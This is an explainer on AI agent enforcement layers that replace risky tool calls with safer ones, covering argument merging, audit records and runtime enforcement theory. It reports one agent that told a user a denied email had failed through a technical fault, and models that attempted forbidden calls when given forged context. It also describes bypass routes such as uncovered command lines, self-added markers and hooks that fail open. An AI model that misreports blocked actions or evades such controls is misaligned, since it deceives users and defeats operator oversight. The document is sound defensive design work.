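# Replacing a risky tool call with a safer one in AI agent systems, and recording what was originally requested

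## Tool calls, enforcement layers and the choice to replace a call

Tool substitution is a way to control AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. When the agent requests one tool, code between the agent and its tools runs a safer one instead. The method suits actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data. Because the action taken differs from the one the agent requested, it matters who is told about the replacement and what the records include.

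Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old material from a shared drive, and the agent requests the tool `delete_folder` for the folder `/shared/old-reports`. The code between the agent and its tools runs `move_to_quarantine` on that folder instead. The folder stays in quarantine for 30 days, during which someone with the right access can restore it. The system then erases it.

### How an agent acts

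A language model produces text and cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. The operator, whoever deploys and configures the agent, therefore gives the model a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a format for its arguments, the values it needs, such as a folder path. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to run one of these tools with given arguments.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cycle in which the application around the model reads the tool name and arguments from the model's response, runs the operation, and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The model then produces either another call or a final answer, and the application repeats the cycle until the model stops making calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. The model's context is everything it works from at a given step (instructions,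 the user's messages, its own earlier calls and the results).

A tool call is thus only a request, and other code can inspect it before anything happens. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only the format the operator supplied and the result that comes back. If the application runs something else under the name `delete_folder`, the context doesn't show this unless someone adds that information.

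An operator's code usually cannot replace calls to Anthropic's own web search and code execution tools, because these run on Anthropic's servers and finish before the operator's application sees the response.

### The enforcement layer

An enforcement layer is ordinary code outside the model, between the agent and its tools. It checks every tool call against rules the operator wrote in advance, and can change or stop the call before it runs.

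Operators could put the same rules, such as never deleting a shared folder, into the model's instructions. When Microsoft presented its own specification for enforcement layers in June 2026, it described such instructions as useful but not enforceable, because they sit in the same stream of text as the user's messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. In an internal test that Microsoft reported in April 2026, a system with only written safety instructions had a policy violation rate of 26.67% on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. Microsoft may have an interest in this result because it publishes a remedy for the problem, and a set of prompts made up mostly of attacks is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the argument for enforcing rules in outside code requires only that written rules sometimes fail, and other evidence also suggests that they do. *Instruction Self-Arbitration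 Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that three of four models attempted a forbidden call in more than 99% of trials when their context held a forged record, while the fourth never attempted it. A correct check in the tool-running software refuses such a call whatever the model produces.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for enforcement layers, treats the model, the software that coordinates it, user input and tool output as untrusted. The system must therefore trust the enforcement layer, and an attacker who gains control of that layer undoes every guarantee. Calls must also pass through the layer for it to control them. For example, a layer that inspects calls to `delete_folder` doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same folder through a command line that the layer doesn't cover.

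The operator can run the layer as a gateway, a separate program that the calls pass through, or place it inside the agent's own program. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, support the second arrangement through hooks, which are points where the framework runs the operator's code, for example just before a tool call. Errico rates gateways as harder to bypass, but code inside the agent's program can read the whole conversation, while a gateway may receive only the calls and their results.

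### The possible responses to a call

Faced with the request to delete the folder, an enforcement layer has six possible responses.

| Response | What runs | What comes back to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `delete_folder`, as requested | The tool's ordinary result |
| Deny | Nothing | A refusal, usually with a reason |
| Ask a person | Nothing until someone answers, then `delete_folder` or nothing | A result or a refusal, after a wait |
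| Return advice | Nothing, until the agent makes a new call | An explanation of what to change |
| Rewrite the arguments | `delete_folder` with other arguments, such as a narrower path | The result of the changed call |
| Substitute the tool | `move_to_quarantine` | A result in whatever wording the operator has chosen |

The requested call is the tool name and arguments the agent produced, and the executed call is the tool name and arguments that ran. When the layer allows a call, the two are the same, and when it denies one, there is no executed call. Only argument rewriting and tool substitution produce an executed call that differs from the requested one. In a substitution, the replacement may include arguments the agent never supplied, such as the 30 days in the example.

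Most published lists of responses are shorter. *Agentao* (2026), a design for agent software, has three outcomes: allow, ask and deny. Errico has five, including deferral, which suspends a call until the layer has more information, and modification, which changes a call's parameters but not the tool. The draft Agent Policy Specification's *Tool Call Policy* also describes its changes as changes to arguments. The closest match to the table is in Strands Agents, an open-source framework, where the operator's code can let a call proceed, deny it, return guidance, ask for confirmation or transform it. None of these lists has a separate entry for replacing one tool with another, but a hook in Strands Agents can swap the tool before it runs, and the documentation gives an example in which a safer tool replaces a sensitive one.

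### Why an operator might substitute

Denying a risky call is the simplest protection, but it leaves the task undone. In *I tried out the Interventions feature of Strands Agents*, Kamino (2026) gave an agent a deletion tool, blocked the tool with a rule, and asked the agent to delete the log files in a temporary directory. The agent tried to delete two files, reported that it lacked permission, and advised the user to delete them by hand or find an administrator. This was one run with a small model, but it shows how, after a denial, a person may still delete the files without the enforcement layer checking the deletion or quarantining the files.

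Asking a person for approval leaves the decision with someone who can judge the case, but it causes interruptions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied an approval policy to recordings of 1,209 benign agent runs and found that it would have stopped for permission 1,904 times. That is about 1.57 stops per run, or more than one call in five. No one actually answered these prompts, and all the recordings came from benchmark tasks and a single older model, so the figure is a rough guide at best to any real workplace. Errico is concerned that as prompts pile up, overloaded reviewers begin to approve them without reading. Substituting a safer call requires no human attention at the time of the call.

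Returning advice to the agent is a stronger alternative to substitution. In another of Kamino's trials, the layer rejected an email and returned a note that it lacked a signature, and the agent added one and sent the email again. In the folder example, the layer would refuse the deletion and suggest `move_to_quarantine`, which the agent would then request. When this works, the case for substitution is weak, because the task continues without anyone stepping in and the agent makes the safer call itself. But it takes another round trip and depends on the model following the advice. Kamino warns that a model may ignore the feedback and repeat the same call indefinitely, and recommends a cap on attempts. Substitution produces the safer action on the first attempt, whether or not the model would have followed advice.

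The remaining reason is reversibility. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a side effect as reversible when the software that runs the agent can restore the affected object's earlier state from a recent snapshot it holds, without outside coordination. By this definition, sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration. They require a full record of the earlier state, an actor who can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

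Quarantine meets the first condition for 30 days. If only administrators can open the quarantine, it meets the second for the operator but not for the user. It fails the third if, for example, an outside partner finds the folder missing and acts on its absence. Restoring files can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy without checking for changes erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. A colleague who creates a new `/shared/old-reports` during the 30 days could lose work the same way. It is also not always obvious which tools are reversible. Sufi reviewed a sample of the pair's draft classifications, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class. An operator who picks a replacement because it seems reversible should probably test the recovery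 before relying on it.

A system can also make a deletion reversible without replacing the call. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot of the affected resource before any destructive action and then letting the action run, so the requested and executed calls stay identical. On a drive that the operator controls, reversibility alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer substitution, and the choice may depend on practical points, such as the storage needed for a second copy of a large folder. Neither method can recall an email or a published message. For irreversible external actions, *Parallax* falls back on human approval.

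### What substitution gives up

Despite these advantages, a replacement call can defeat the purpose of the request because it does something different from what the agent asked for. If the user wanted to free disk space, a quarantined folder may still occupy it for a month. If the user wanted to get rid of personal data, the data still exist. The operator wrote the substitution rule (which calls to replace, and with which tool and arguments) before either request arrived and without knowing the reason for it.

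Kamino's trial of argument rewriting shows the same problem on a small scale. The user asked the agent to post an office's main telephone number to an internal channel and invite colleagues to share it. A rule against telephone numbers worked as written and masked the number, so the channel received an invitation to share a number that was missing from the message. The posting tool returned only "Posted", which was true but didn't indicate that the masking had made the message useless.

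### Who learns of the change

The agent, the user, and a reviewer who examines the events later all have an interest in knowing about a substitution. A substitution is disclosed to a party who receives a report of it and silent toward a party who does not. Because the same substitution can be disclosed to the reviewer and silent toward the agent, calling it "silent" is unclear without naming the party.

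The agent learns what happened only from its context, which in practice means the result of the call. AWS re:Post's *Using Strands hooks to deterministically control your agent* explains that in Strands, the model receives the reason for a cancelled call as a tool result, and a hook that runs after a call can rewrite the result so that the model never sees the original. If a folder was moved to quarantine instead of deleted, an operator can have the hook return "moved to quarantine for 30 days" or "folder deleted". With the second wording, the agent plans its next steps on the false premise that the folder is gone.

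Users usually rely on the agent's account of what happened. If the agent isn't told about the quarantine, it will tell the user that the folder is gone, and the user will have no reason to look for it within the 30 days. Even if the agent is told, it may not inform the user accurately. In one of Kamino's runs, the layer denied an email and gave the missing signature as the reason, but the agent told the user that the email system had a technical fault. An operator who wants the user to know would do better to notify the user separately than to rely on the agent.

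The reviewer may be an engineer, an auditor or an investigator, and may read the audit record months later, when the quarantine has expired and nobody remembers the task. The audit record is the stored account of a tool call, used to establish what happened and who decided it. If it contains only the executed call, the agent appears to have chosen the cautious option, and if it contains only the requested call, the agent appears to have deleted the folder. Ordinary technical choices can produce either gap. In Strands, the operator's pieces of code run in sequence and later ones receive the altered content, so a logger that runs after a rewriting step stores only the altered version. The default telemetry of Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* omits both the tool arguments and their replacements to protect secrets and personal data. A reviewer with only this telemetry could see that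 the layer had changed a call but could not reconstruct either version.

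## How a substitution is carried out, step by step

The enforcement layer first copies the request, because a reviewer can compare the requested call with the executed call only if the layer makes the copy before changing anything. The layer then builds the replacement call, checks it, runs it and replies to the agent.

Suppose the agent in the folder example requests `delete_folder` with `path` set to `/srv/reports/2024`, `recursive` set to true and `retention_days` set to 0. `retention_days` is the number of days the system keeps a recoverable copy, so 0 means it keeps no copy. The operator's substitution rule replaces the call with `quarantine_folder` and fixes `retention_days` at 30.

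```
substitute(call):
    requested = frozen_copy(call)               # 1. capture the request
    rule      = match(rules, requested)         # 2. match a rule
    tool      = rule.replacement                # 3. choose the replacement
    mapped    = rule.map(requested.arguments)   # 4. map the arguments
    arguments = merge(mapped, rule.fixed)       # 5. merge: fixed values win
    require valid(arguments, tool.schema)       # 6. validate the new call
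    require policy(tool, arguments) == ALLOW    # 7. check policy again
    result    = run(tool, arguments)            # 8. run it
    return reply(requested.id, result, notice)  # 9. answer the original call
```

If the condition on a `require` line is false, nothing runs and the agent gets an error under the original identifier. A call that matches no substitution rule leaves the procedure at step 2, and the layer applies its other rules to it.

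### Capturing the request and finding the rule

The copy of the original call must include nested values, and no later code should be able to change it. Hooks often work directly on the live call. CrewAI's *tool hooks*, a guide to another agent framework, advises developers to change the arguments in place and never to replace the object that holds them. A logger that keeps only a reference to that object will later read the altered values. A shallow copy doesn't fully solve this, because the copy and the live call still share any nested object, such as a set of options. *Tool call policy hooks* describes a safer arrangement in the agent software OpenClaw, which gives each piece of hook code its own isolated copy of the original call.

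The *ToolCallContext* in Agent Policy Specification is a reasonable starting list of what to copy: the tool name and arguments as the model requested them, the message that produced the call, identifiers for the agent and session, and the time. It lacks an identifier for the call itself, which the layer needs at step 9.

A mistake in matching is hard to notice because a rule that never matches produces no error, and the deletion runs. Anthropic documents two ways this can happen in the hooks of Claude Code, its coding agent. First, tools from an external server called `memory` have names such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`. Claude Code treats the pattern `mcp__memory` as an exact name, so it matches none of these tools, and the operator has to write `mcp__memory__.*` instead. Second, if a plugin supplies the server, the tool names have a longer prefix, and a pattern written for the short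 prefix never matches. *Metis* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, resolves built-in tools, plugin tools and tools from external servers through one registry before any call runs. This gives the layer a single place to match names. The operator should still send a test call to each risky tool and confirm that the rule fires.

Two rules can also match the same call and name different replacements. In Strands Agents, the last hook to select a tool determines which one runs, and by default hooks run in the order the operator's code registers them. An operator who later adds a rule sending large folders to `archive_folder` could override the quarantine without any warning. The operator can prevent this by setting explicit priorities or by refusing any call that two rules would replace differently.

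### Mapping the arguments

Mapping translates the agent's arguments into the replacement tool's arguments. In the example, `path` carries over unchanged, but another tool might use the name `source` or measure retention in hours instead of days. The Strands Agents example of a safer tool replaces the tool and its name but keeps the arguments. This works only if both tools accept the same arguments and the arguments mean the same thing in both.

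`quarantine_folder` has no `recursive` argument, so the rule must either drop it or refuse the call. Dropping `recursive: true` is harmless here because quarantine moves a folder with everything in it. But in many deletion tools, `recursive: false` means the folder should be deleted only if it is empty. If the mapping drops that value, the layer moves a non-empty folder that the requested call would have left alone. Dropping `dry_run: true` would be worse, because a call meant only as a preview would then move the folder.

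A sensible rule lists the arguments it may drop and the values they may have, and refuses any call that would require dropping anything else. An overly strict list will cause some needless refusals, but the operator will see them. A wrongly dropped argument is much harder to spot because the call succeeds.

### Merging the fixed arguments

The merge follows one rule:

**executed arguments = mapped arguments overridden by fixed arguments**

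Let M be the mapped arguments, F the fixed arguments and E the executed arguments. For every argument name k in M or F, E(k) = F(k) if F contains k, and E(k) = M(k) otherwise. The order matters whenever M and F share a name, as they do here.

| | `path` | `retention_days` | Effect on the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped arguments | `/srv/reports/2024` | 0 | |
| Fixed arguments | none | 30 | |
| Executed, if fixed values win | `/srv/reports/2024` | 30 | Recoverable for 30 days |
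| Executed, if the agent's values win | `/srv/reports/2024` | 0 | Erased at once |

If the agent's values take precedence, the safeguard is lost. A reviewer who checks only tool names won't notice, because the tool that ran was still `quarantine_folder`.

A developer can let the agent's value survive the merge by passing the two sets of values to the merge function in the wrong order, which produces no error. An operator can do the same by writing a default where a fixed value is needed. In an example from Connic, a hook sets a search limit of 10 only when the agent has not supplied one. A default works for a search limit, but a default retention of 30 days would leave the agent's `retention_days` value of 0 in place. Leaving `retention_days` out of the mapping can add some protection, because the agent's value then never reaches the merge.

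The Strands Agents recipe for fixed arguments merges in the right order, so the operator's values replace whatever the agent supplied. But if an operator combines it with substitution, the hook that swaps the tools has to run first, because the fixed-argument hook looks up values under the call's current tool name. Suppose the operator has listed a retention of 30 days under `quarantine_folder`. If the fixed-argument hook runs before the swap, the call is still named `delete_folder`, so the hook finds nothing to apply and the quarantine then runs with a retention of 0.

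### Nested options, nulls and lists

When arguments are nested, "override" has more than one meaning. Suppose the mapped arguments include an `options` object in which the agent has set `reason` to "old reports" and `skip_backup` to true, and the substitution rule fixes `options` to `{"notify_owner": true}`.

| Method | `options` in the executed call |
|---|---|
| Shallow merge | `{"notify_owner": true}` |
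| Deep merge | `{"reason": "old reports", "skip_backup": true, "notify_owner": true}` |

A shallow merge compares only the top-level names, so the operator's `options` replaces the agent's entirely and the reason is lost. A deep merge combines the two objects name by name, which keeps the reason but also keeps `skip_backup`, which the operator didn't think to list. The Strands recipe uses a shallow merge. This is probably the better default for a safety rule, because the operator controls everything inside any object the rule sets. A deep merge is reasonable if the operator has checked all the nested settings and set the risky ones.

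Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, published as the internet standard RFC 7396, define a deep merge for JSON, the text format in which tool arguments usually travel. Their procedure takes a target and a patch, and the patch wins. For substitution, the mapped arguments are the target and the fixed arguments are the patch. A null in the patch deletes the name from the target, so fixing `options` to `{"skip_backup": null, "notify_owner": true}` gives:

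`{"reason": "old reports", "notify_owner": true}`

This makes it easy to remove a dangerous setting, but it also prevents a patch from setting a value to null. Suppose a null `retention_days` means "keep forever" in `quarantine_folder`, and the operator fixes it at null. Under JSON Merge Patch, the executed call has no `retention_days` at all, and the tool may reject the call or apply its own default. The Strands recipe would pass the null through, and the tool would keep the folder forever. Hoffman and Snell recommend their format only for documents that don't use explicit nulls.

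Getting the order wrong also does more harm with this method. If a developer treats the agent's arguments as the patch, an agent that sends `retention_days: null` deletes the operator's 30-day setting.

Lists can also cause errors, because JSON Merge Patch replaces them whole. If the agent asks to leave the subfolder `contracts` in place, and the rule sets the list of exempt subfolders to `["audit"]`, `contracts` drops off the list and the layer quarantines it. The same problem arises in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, which has long let operators' code rewrite requests before they take effect. Its *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends adding to a list where possible instead of replacing it.

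### Validating the new call

A tool's schema specifies the names and types of its arguments and which ones are required. Validation compares the merged arguments with the schema of `quarantine_folder`, even if an earlier check used the schema of `delete_folder`. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a strict mode which guarantees that the model's arguments match the schema of the tool it calls, but this guarantee does not cover calls assembled by the enforcement layer. The operator should also set the schema to reject unlisted arguments, since JSON Schema, the usual format, accepts them by default.

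If validation fails, the agent usually can't fix the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. This works when the error concerns the tool Claude called. But if `quarantine_folder` has replaced `delete_folder` and requires an `owner`, a "missing owner" error may lead the agent to add `owner` to a new `delete_folder` call, where it means nothing. It is better to treat the failure as a fault in the substitution rule, tell the agent that the operation is unavailable, and alert the operator.

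Valid arguments can still be dangerous. For example, a schema that requires only a whole number accepts a retention of 0. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, replayed recorded tool calls with unsafe ones mixed in, and schema checks alone blocked none of the unsafe calls. The tools were simulated, and a schema with tighter limits might have blocked some. In the folder example, a minimum of 1 for `retention_days` would stop the call if someone had reversed the merge.

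### Checking policy a second time

The first policy check covered `delete_folder`. By step 7 the layer is about to run a different tool with different values, which other rules may forbid. For example, the operator may prohibit moving files that are under a legal hold, or limit the quarantine to ten folders a day. Under a daily limit, whether the replacement is allowed could depend on how many folders were quarantined earlier that day. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formally defines a rewrite as safe if adding the replacement to any acceptable history of actions leaves the history acceptable.

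Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets out a suitable order. All modifications happen first, then the system validates the modified object, and then the operator's validating code can reject it. In Kubernetes' example of a conflict this order catches, an operator's code sets the processor share a program requests higher than the program's own limit, so the system rejects the combination. A fixed argument can likewise conflict with an argument from the agent, even if each is fine alone.

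The algorithm in Sigdel and Baral evaluates the policy once, asks a person for approval if needed, and then transforms the call and runs it. The approval request is based on the call before the transformation. The accompanying decision may list the planned changes, but the algorithm doesn't check the transformed call.

OpenClaw handles approval better because it freezes the selected arguments when a hook asks for approval. Later hooks can still block the call but cannot change what the person approved. Each hook receives the original arguments without any earlier rewrites, which protects the request from tampering but also prevents a checking hook from seeing what another hook's rewrite produced. An operator who wants a second check on the rewrite would have to put it elsewhere, such as inside the replacement tool.

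### Replacements that loop

The replacement can also match a substitution rule. Suppose the operator's rule replaces every tool whose name ends in `_folder` with `quarantine_folder`. The replacement's name has the same ending, so the second check triggers the rule again, and a layer that applies rules until none match will loop forever without running a tool. Two rules can also form a loop. For example, one might replace quarantine calls with archive calls when quarantine is nearly full, while the other replaces archive calls with quarantine calls for recent folders.

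The Kubernetes documentation warns of two kinds of loop. In the first, code that responds to every request and creates an event object for each change will also respond to its own event objects. In the second, one component adds a label and another removes it, so each change triggers the next. To prevent the first, the documentation recommends marking the objects the code creates and excluding marked objects from the requests that trigger it. An enforcement layer can mark its replacement calls too, but it must keep the mark outside the arguments, because otherwise an agent could add the mark to its own calls and escape the rules.

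The pseudocode avoids loops by accepting only "allow" at step 7, so each request gets at most one replacement. As a result, the layer refuses some calls that a second replacement could have made acceptable. A system that needs longer chains of replacements can keep a list of the rules it has applied to the request and refuse the call if a rule comes up again.

Under Kubernetes guidelines, rewrites should also be idempotent, meaning that running a rewrite on its own output changes nothing. Rewrites that set fixed arguments meet this requirement, because setting `retention_days` to 30 twice has the same effect as setting it once. A rule that adds the current time to a folder name does not, because a second pass would add a second timestamp. The requirement applies to the whole set of rewrites as well as to each one. If one rule sets the retention to 30 and another sets it to 60, each is idempotent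 alone, but they will keep overwriting each other.

### When a step breaks

Any of these steps can fail because of a programming error, a timeout or a server that is down. A layer that fails open then lets the requested call go ahead, which keeps the agent working but removes the protection. One that fails closed stops the call, which keeps the protection but interrupts the agent's work.

Claude Code mostly fails open. If a hook fails to start or prints a malformed decision, Anthropic says the action goes ahead by default, and for tool calls the user sees an error notice. A hook script can stop the call by exiting with code 2. Most other error codes do not, so a checking script that crashes with the common error code 1 lets the deletion run. Operators can change this by setting the hook's `onFailure` option to "block". OpenClaw is stricter about approvals and denies any call whose approval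 request goes unanswered.

Kubernetes rejects a request by default when the code that rewrites it fails, but its documentation recommends letting the request through and having a separate validator check the final state. For tool calls, this would mean that if the substitution code crashes, the original call continues to an independent check, which refuses every `delete_folder` call. Ordinary calls still work during the outage, and the risky call does not run. The check must run in a separate program, because a check in the same program may crash along with the substitution code. An operator can also give the agent's program credentials that do not permit deletion, so that the drive rejects any deletion that gets past the substitution layer.

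If the replacement tool is unavailable, for example because the quarantine is full, the layer must refuse the call. Falling back to `delete_folder` would remove the protection without anyone deciding to.

Once the tool has started, failing closed no longer guarantees that nothing happened. If the connection drops halfway through a move, some files may be in quarantine and others still in place. Reporting "folder not moved" would be wrong, and a retry could make things worse. The layer should report the outcome as unknown and, if it can, find out where the files are.

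### Returning the result to the agent

Each tool call from the model has an identifier, and Anthropic requires the result to repeat that identifier and come directly after the call in the conversation. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* adds that every call needs a result, so the layer must reply even when it refuses a call. When the layer runs `quarantine_folder` in place of `delete_folder`, it therefore returns the output under the identifier of the `delete_folder` call.

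The tool result format has no field for reporting a substitution. A result in Anthropic's interface contains the identifier, the content and an optional error flag, but not the name of the tool that ran. Strands Agents' *ToolResultBlockData* contains an identifier, a status, the content and an optional error object, and it also omits the tool name. The agent learns of the change only if the operator's code writes it into the content or alters the call in the conversation. This leaves three forms of reply.

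| Reply | Call shown in the agent's context | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| Plain result | `delete_folder` | "Completed" |
| Result under the new tool name | `quarantine_folder` | "Completed" |
| Result with an explicit note | `delete_folder` | "Not deleted. An operator rule moved the folder to quarantine, where it is recoverable for 30 days." |

If the system returns only the safer call's result, the agent gets no notice that its original call was replaced. This requires no extra work, so an operator who hasn't thought about it is likely to end up with this behavior.

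The example from Strands Agents uses the new tool name "so the model sees the substitution", as a comment in its code explains. This is an improvement, since the agent can now tell that the folder is in quarantine. But nothing in the call shows that the agent asked for a deletion, so the agent may conclude that it chose quarantine itself. If so, it has no reason to tell the user that their instruction was not followed. The conversation also no longer contains the name of the requested tool, so the copy from step 1 may be the only record of it.

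An explicit note should state what the agent requested, what ran instead, the folder's current state, and what to do if the user needs a permanent deletion. Without that last part, an agent that still considers the task unfinished may request the deletion again. The layer should leave the error flag off, since the quarantine succeeded and an error could prompt a retry.

The note must also be in a part of the result that reaches the model. OpenClaw lets tools return structured details alongside the content, but removes them before passing the result to the model. A note stored in those details would appear in the user interface or a diagnostic tool, but the agent would not receive it.

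### Testing whether the replacement is safer

A tool with a reassuring name can still be unsafe, as the retention of 0 shows, so the operator has to compare the two calls using their actual arguments and the conditions they will run under.

The operator can best test reversibility by quarantining a test folder with the fixed arguments, restoring it, and comparing its contents and access permissions with those it had before. The operator should repeat the test near the end of the 30 days, and with the user's own access rights if users are supposed to restore folders without help.

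The replacement should also affect no more than the requested call would have. For example, if the path is a link to a folder elsewhere, a deletion tool might remove only the link, while the quarantine tool follows it and moves the real folder. The rule may also misjudge which files are involved. OpenClaw gives hooks a list of the paths a call will probably touch, but warns that the list can be incomplete or too broad.

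The layer should confirm that the user could have made the original change, and the replacement should have only the access it needs. For example, `delete_folder` may run with the user's permissions, while `quarantine_folder` runs under an administrative account that can move anything on the drive. An agent could then remove a colleague's folder by requesting a deletion that the drive would have refused. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures, lists narrowly scoped credentials and separate permissions for each tool among the common layers of protection.

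Quarantine may also have side effects, such as copying confidential files to a second server, sending notices to everyone who uses the folder, or breaking a program that reads from it. In the system from Sigdel and Baral, each tool has labels for whether it reads, writes, deletes, uses the network or runs other programs, and the policy can take these into account. The labels help with a first comparison, but they depend on the tool's developer and are too coarse to show that a quarantine sends email. A trial in a test environment is more informative.

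It may be unclear which call is safer. A quarantine might be easy to reverse but expose personal data to more people, so the right choice depends on what is in the folder. If the substitution rule doesn't settle the choice, the operator should probably have the layer ask a person or deny the call.

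## What the theory of runtime enforcement says about replacing actions

Runtime enforcement theory is a branch of computer security about what an enforcement layer can guarantee for every run of a program. Testing a substitution rule on a sample folder, by contrast, covers only the cases someone thought to try. In the theory, the layer is called a monitor, and a run is a sequence of actions, such as `read(a)`, `delete(a)`, `write(b)`. For an AI agent, the actions are tool calls.

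### Monitors that can only halt

The usual starting point is Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or might have done in other runs. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that rule out some identifiable "bad thing".

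More exactly, a set G of acceptable runs is a safety property if every run outside G has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into G. A monitor that can only stop the program is limited to enforcing safety properties because it has to stop a violation after finitely many steps. The program may also end at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable run continue, even if later steps might repair it.

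A ban on sending messages after reading a file meets the definition. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it terminates the program if it tries to send a message in the "file read" state. A guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service does not meet the definition, because however long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive later. Schneider's monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller provide the service.

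Monitors that can only halt a program can't enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but halting the program can't enforce it because time keeps passing. Halting does work if the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds.

Schneider also considered replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one and judged this "not materially different" from halting. In the version he discusses, the monitor notifies the program, which then picks another step, much as an agent does when a layer returns advice. Adding this option to halting doesn't change which policies monitors can enforce.

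A ban on `delete_folder` is a safety property, so a layer that can only halt the agent could enforce it. Replacing the call with `move_to_quarantine` lets the agent keep working but does not strengthen the ban.

### Edit automata

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors with more ways to respond. An edit automaton reads the program's actions one at a time and, depending on its current state, can let an action run, suppress it, insert other actions, or terminate the program.

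An automaton that can suppress and insert actions can replace one action with another. When the program requests `delete(a)`, the automaton inserts `quarantine(a)` while the deletion is still pending, and then suppresses the deletion. In the formal model, an automaton can insert actions only while it has a requested action to read. If it suppressed the deletion first, it couldn't insert the quarantine until the program requested another action, which might never happen.

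| Requested action | What the automaton does | What has run so far |
|---|---|---|
| `read(a)` | Lets it run | `read(a)` |
| `delete(a)` | Inserts `quarantine(a)`, suppresses `delete(a)` | `read(a)`; `quarantine(a)` |
| `write(b)` | Lets it run | `read(a)`; `quarantine(a)`; `write(b)` |

Enforcement theory usually judges a monitor by two conditions. Soundness means that every output sequence obeys the policy. Transparency means that if the program's own sequence already obeys the policy, the monitor doesn't change its meaning. Let σ be the requested sequence, σ′ the sequence that runs, and P(σ) the statement that σ obeys the policy. Then:

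- **Soundness:** P(σ′) holds for every σ.
- **Transparency:** if P(σ) holds, then σ′ ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "is equivalent to", and whoever defines the policy decides what counts as equivalent. The strictest definition requires the two sequences to be identical, while a looser one might ignore the order of two actions. The automaton in the table meets both conditions even under the strictest definition, because its output never contains a deletion and it leaves any sequence without deletions unchanged.

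*Edit automata* (2005), the journal version of the work, shows that what edit automata can enforce depends on whether they may delay actions. If the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable sequence as soon as it arrives, and can't rule out any sequence in advance, edit automata can enforce only the policies that halting monitors can. If the monitor may hold actions back and release them later, edit automata can enforce any policy on finite sequences, as long as a computer can check whether a sequence obeys it and the policy allows doing nothing.

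The quarantine automaton doesn't delay actions, so it can enforce no more policies than a halting monitor can. Delaying actions lets a monitor enforce more policies, such as one requiring every finished run to unlock each file it has locked. A halting monitor can't enforce this policy. If it allows `lock(f)`, the program may end with the file still locked, and if it blocks `lock(f)`, it stops runs that would have unlocked the file later. An edit automaton can enforce the policy because it can delay `lock(f)`.

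| Requested action | What runs | What the automaton holds back |
|---|---|---|
| `lock(f)` | Nothing | `lock(f)` |
| `read(f)` | Nothing | `lock(f)`; `read(f)` |
| `write(f)` | Nothing | `lock(f)`; `read(f)`; `write(f)` |
| `unlock(f)` | `lock(f)`; `read(f)`; `write(f)`; `unlock(f)` | Nothing |

If the program ends before it requests the unlock, nothing has run and no file stays locked.

Holding actions back doesn't always work for runs that never end. Suppose a policy requires every locked file to be unlocked eventually, and a program always locks its next file before it unlocks the previous one. The run is acceptable because every file is eventually unlocked, but after the first step some file is always locked. The automaton therefore never releases any actions and suppresses the whole run. The method does work for policies under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely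 many of its opening parts are.

Monitors that rewrite actions are also harder to combine than Schneider's halting monitors, which enforce all of their policies when used together. Suppose one monitor forbids quarantining confidential folders, and a second monitor after it turns deletions into quarantines. A request to delete a confidential folder passes the first monitor, and the second turns it into a forbidden quarantine. An enforcement layer therefore has to check policy again after it builds the replacement call.

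### How to correct a bad sequence

Transparency constrains the monitor only when the input obeys the policy. When the input breaks the policy, the output only has to comply with the policy, and many outputs do. In the quarantine example, the monitor could replace `delete(a)` with a second `read(a)` or with nothing. It could also run a `write(b)` that blanks an unrelated file, because the policy bans only deletions. A monitor that did any of these would still be sound and transparent. Ray's definition of a safe rewrite leaves the same gap.

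Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found the problem when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that the main example in *Edit automata* enforces its own policy. In the example, anyone who takes apples from a market must pay for them, and the monitor issues a warning if payment doesn't follow at once. *Edit automata* states this policy in English, so they had to formalise it themselves. They then compared the automaton drawn for the example with the one constructed by the general proof in *Edit automata*.

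| Customer's actions | Output Bielova and Massacci expected | Automaton drawn for the example | Automaton from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay(1)`; `take(1)` | `pay(1)`; `take(1)` | `take(1)`; `pay(1)` | `pay(1)`; `take(1)` |
| `take(1)`; `browse`; `pay(2)`; `take(2)` | `warn`; `browse`; `pay(2)`; `take(2)` | `warn`; `take(2)`; `pay(2)` | Nothing |
| `take(1)`; `pay(2)`; `take(2)` | `pay(2)`; `take(2)` | `warn` | Nothing |

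Both automata handle the acceptable sequence in the top row correctly, because the policy treats paying before taking and taking before paying as equivalent. On the other two rows, the automata produce different outputs, and neither matches the expected output. If a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, and then pays for two more, the automaton in the example gives the customer those two, while the automaton in the proof gives nothing. Some of the expected outputs depend on Bielova and Massacci's own reading of the English text, but the difference between the two automata doesn't.

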